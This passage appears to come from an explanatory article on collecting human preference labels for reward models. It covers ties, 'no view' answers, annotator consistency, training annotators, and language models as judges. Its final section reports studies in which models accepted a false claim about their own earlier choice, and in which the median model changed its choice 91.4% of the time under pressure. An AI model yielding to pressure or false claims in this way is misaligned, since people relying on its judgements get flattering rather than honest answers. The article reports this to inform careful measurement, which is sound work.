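The developer should settle the rules before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose whichever rule gives the most convenient model:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| "I have no view" | Leave the label out of training and report how many there were |
| "Equally good" | Keep it as a tie |
| "I can't compare them" | Don't treat it as a tie. Ask about each quality separately |
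| A slight preference that often changes | Keep it, with less weight |
| Answers that change with the wording | Rewrite the question and collect new labels |
| Answers that change with the order | Show each order equally often, and retrain or replace annotators who always choose the same side |
| Steady annotators who disagree with each other | Keep both sides of the disagreement |

To train on ties, the developer needs one of the methods that allow for them. For pairs that people can't compare, the developer could ask which response is kinder and which is more honest, on separate screens. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment in which annotators marked social media posts as hateful or offensive more often when the two questions appeared on separate screens. Models trained on those labels also performed better.

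It can be hard to tell whether to rewrite a question or keep a disagreement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a label into parts:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t. The true label is μ_j, β_j is error due to a difficult or ambiguous item, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ_ijt is variation between occasions, due to tiredness for example. If most of the variation comes from the items, the recommended response is to make the items and instructions clearer. If it comes from lasting differences between annotators, the recommended response is to keep the disagreement and learn more about the annotators, who may each have their own "true" label.

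They tried this on 500 items labelled by four annotators. How often annotators judged their own labels wrong varied greatly by annotator but hardly at all by item. Four people are too few to support a general conclusion. Chew and colleagues also warn that people may agree consistently only because they share a shortcut.

To separate the parts, a developer needs several people to judge the same items more than once. The 400 exact repeats can provide this at no extra cost if they cover 40 pairs, each judged twice by ten of the 40 annotators. However, those 40 pairs may not be typical of the thousands in the full dataset.

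Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving unreliable annotators less weight by multiplying each person's contribution to the loss by a reliability score. If the score is the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way, someone who tosses a coin between A and B still gets half the weight of someone whose answers never change. Doubling the share and subtracting one would instead give the coin-tosser a weight of zero, and someone whose answers match 80% of the time a weight of 0.6.

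Ten repeats are too few to score a person accurately, however. An annotator who matches on eight of them might have a true match rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If the developer dropped everyone with fewer than seven matches, it would lose about 12% of the people whose true rate is 80%. The repeats measure the consistency of the whole dataset much better than that of any one annotator. The developer probably can't screen people in advance either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency they measured.

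They do not show whether filtering or weighting labels in these ways improves a reward model. The developer can test this by training one model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones. It should then check both models' predictions on new pairs against the answers of annotators who gave the same answer twice. These annotators should come from every group, or the test will favour the values of the group whose answers are most consistent.

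Even dropping the "no view" answers from the data changes whose values count. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have a degree and 40 don't, and that 10% of the first group and 40% of the second have no view on a question. That leaves 54 labels from the first group and 24 from the second, so people without degrees make up 40% of the annotators but give only 31% of the labels. Survey researchers would correct for this by giving each label from people without degrees 1.3 times the usual weight. This restores the group's share, but it treats the members who have no view as if they agreed with those who do. The developer should publish the number of "no view" answers in each group, so that others can see how much the weighting relies on this assumption.

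### Training annotators to answer

A developer can try to make people's answers fit the training method instead of adapting the method to the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths.

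There are at least two sensible ways to compare paths. One is by the total points each path earns. Another is by regret, the researchers' term for how far a path falls short of the best possible play. A path that collects a coin but drives away from the goal may earn more points than another path and still have higher regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which winning is better than losing but buying a ticket may still have been a poor decision.

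They tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other, and compared each with a control group:

| Intervention | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the points or the regret beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach people to calculate one of them | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach the rule in one game, then test it in another | 10 | Yes for points, no for regret |
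| Change only the question | 9 | Clearly for points, but not for regret |

In the last test, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead shifted answers significantly towards regret. More conforming answers usually led to a better learned reward, but teaching people to add up points led to a worse one than in the control group.

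Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because they had told everyone what each coin and move was worth. Nobody has given annotators such a scoring system for duty and independence, so training them might create the values it is meant to bring out.

Some instructions would only clarify the question. Annotators might wonder whether to judge the advice for this woman or for anyone in her position, and the developer could tell them which it means without influencing their values. Telling them that family duties should outweigh careers would create the judgement. Much real guidance falls between these two. For example, an instruction to prefer the response that "respects the user's autonomy" favours response B without appearing to.

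Greater consistency can't show whether training clarified the annotators' judgements or created them. In the game, the researchers assigned people to the two rules at random, and both groups conformed more closely to the rule they had learned. The developer could run the same kind of experiment by training half of its annotators and giving the other half only a definition of the task. If training clarifies judgements, the trained half should change their answers less often when a pair is repeated. They should also choose A and B in about the same proportions as the untrained half on pairs where untrained people already hold steady views. If the proportions differ on those pairs too, the developer is probably measuring the effect of its own instructions.

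Wu suggests another approach, in which annotators state their criteria before they answer. This lets them choose the values, but an annotator who has just written "honesty" may feel obliged to choose the more honest response.

### Using a language model instead

A language model may be even less likely than a human annotator to report that it has no preference. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study. When forced to choose, people picked the less popular patient in a pair about 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely took it. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference for most models.

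The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, including coin flips. These models began to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the people's flips. That may be little better than chance. If people flip a coin on 30% of pairs and a model does so at random on 25%, then 70% of the model's flips will be on pairs where the person chose a patient, and it will miss 75% of the people's flips. But no model could do very well at this task, because different people flip coins on different pairs, and the models had to predict all 132 people with one set of rules.

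Models can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models compare pairs of conversations three times, with identical instructions and the option of a tie. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The variation comes from randomness that developers build into how models write, and developers can turn it off. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned it off for a task about the accuracy of summaries, the models' agreement with people did not improve. Taking the majority verdict from three runs with the randomness on improved accuracy by one to three percentage points.

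A model run without randomness gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated exactly, so it always passes that test, as does the commuter who always ticks the first box. A developer therefore has to test the model by reversing the order of the options and rewording the question.

Wu tried a version of the choice-blindness test on fifteen models. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. This test is easier than the one people faced, because the model's explanation was still in the conversation. When the models gave only a letter, without an explanation, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost never accepted the false claim.

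In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but explicitly pressured it to change. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't question a model about its label and treat the revised answer as a considered one. The 91.4% isn't an error rate for ordinary labelling, which involves no such pressure.

Newer models may do better, and a developer can run these checks on the model it plans to use. Even a perfectly consistent model would only predict what people think about the woman and her father. To find out whether it also predicts when people have no view, the developer still needs answers from people who were given the option to say they had none.
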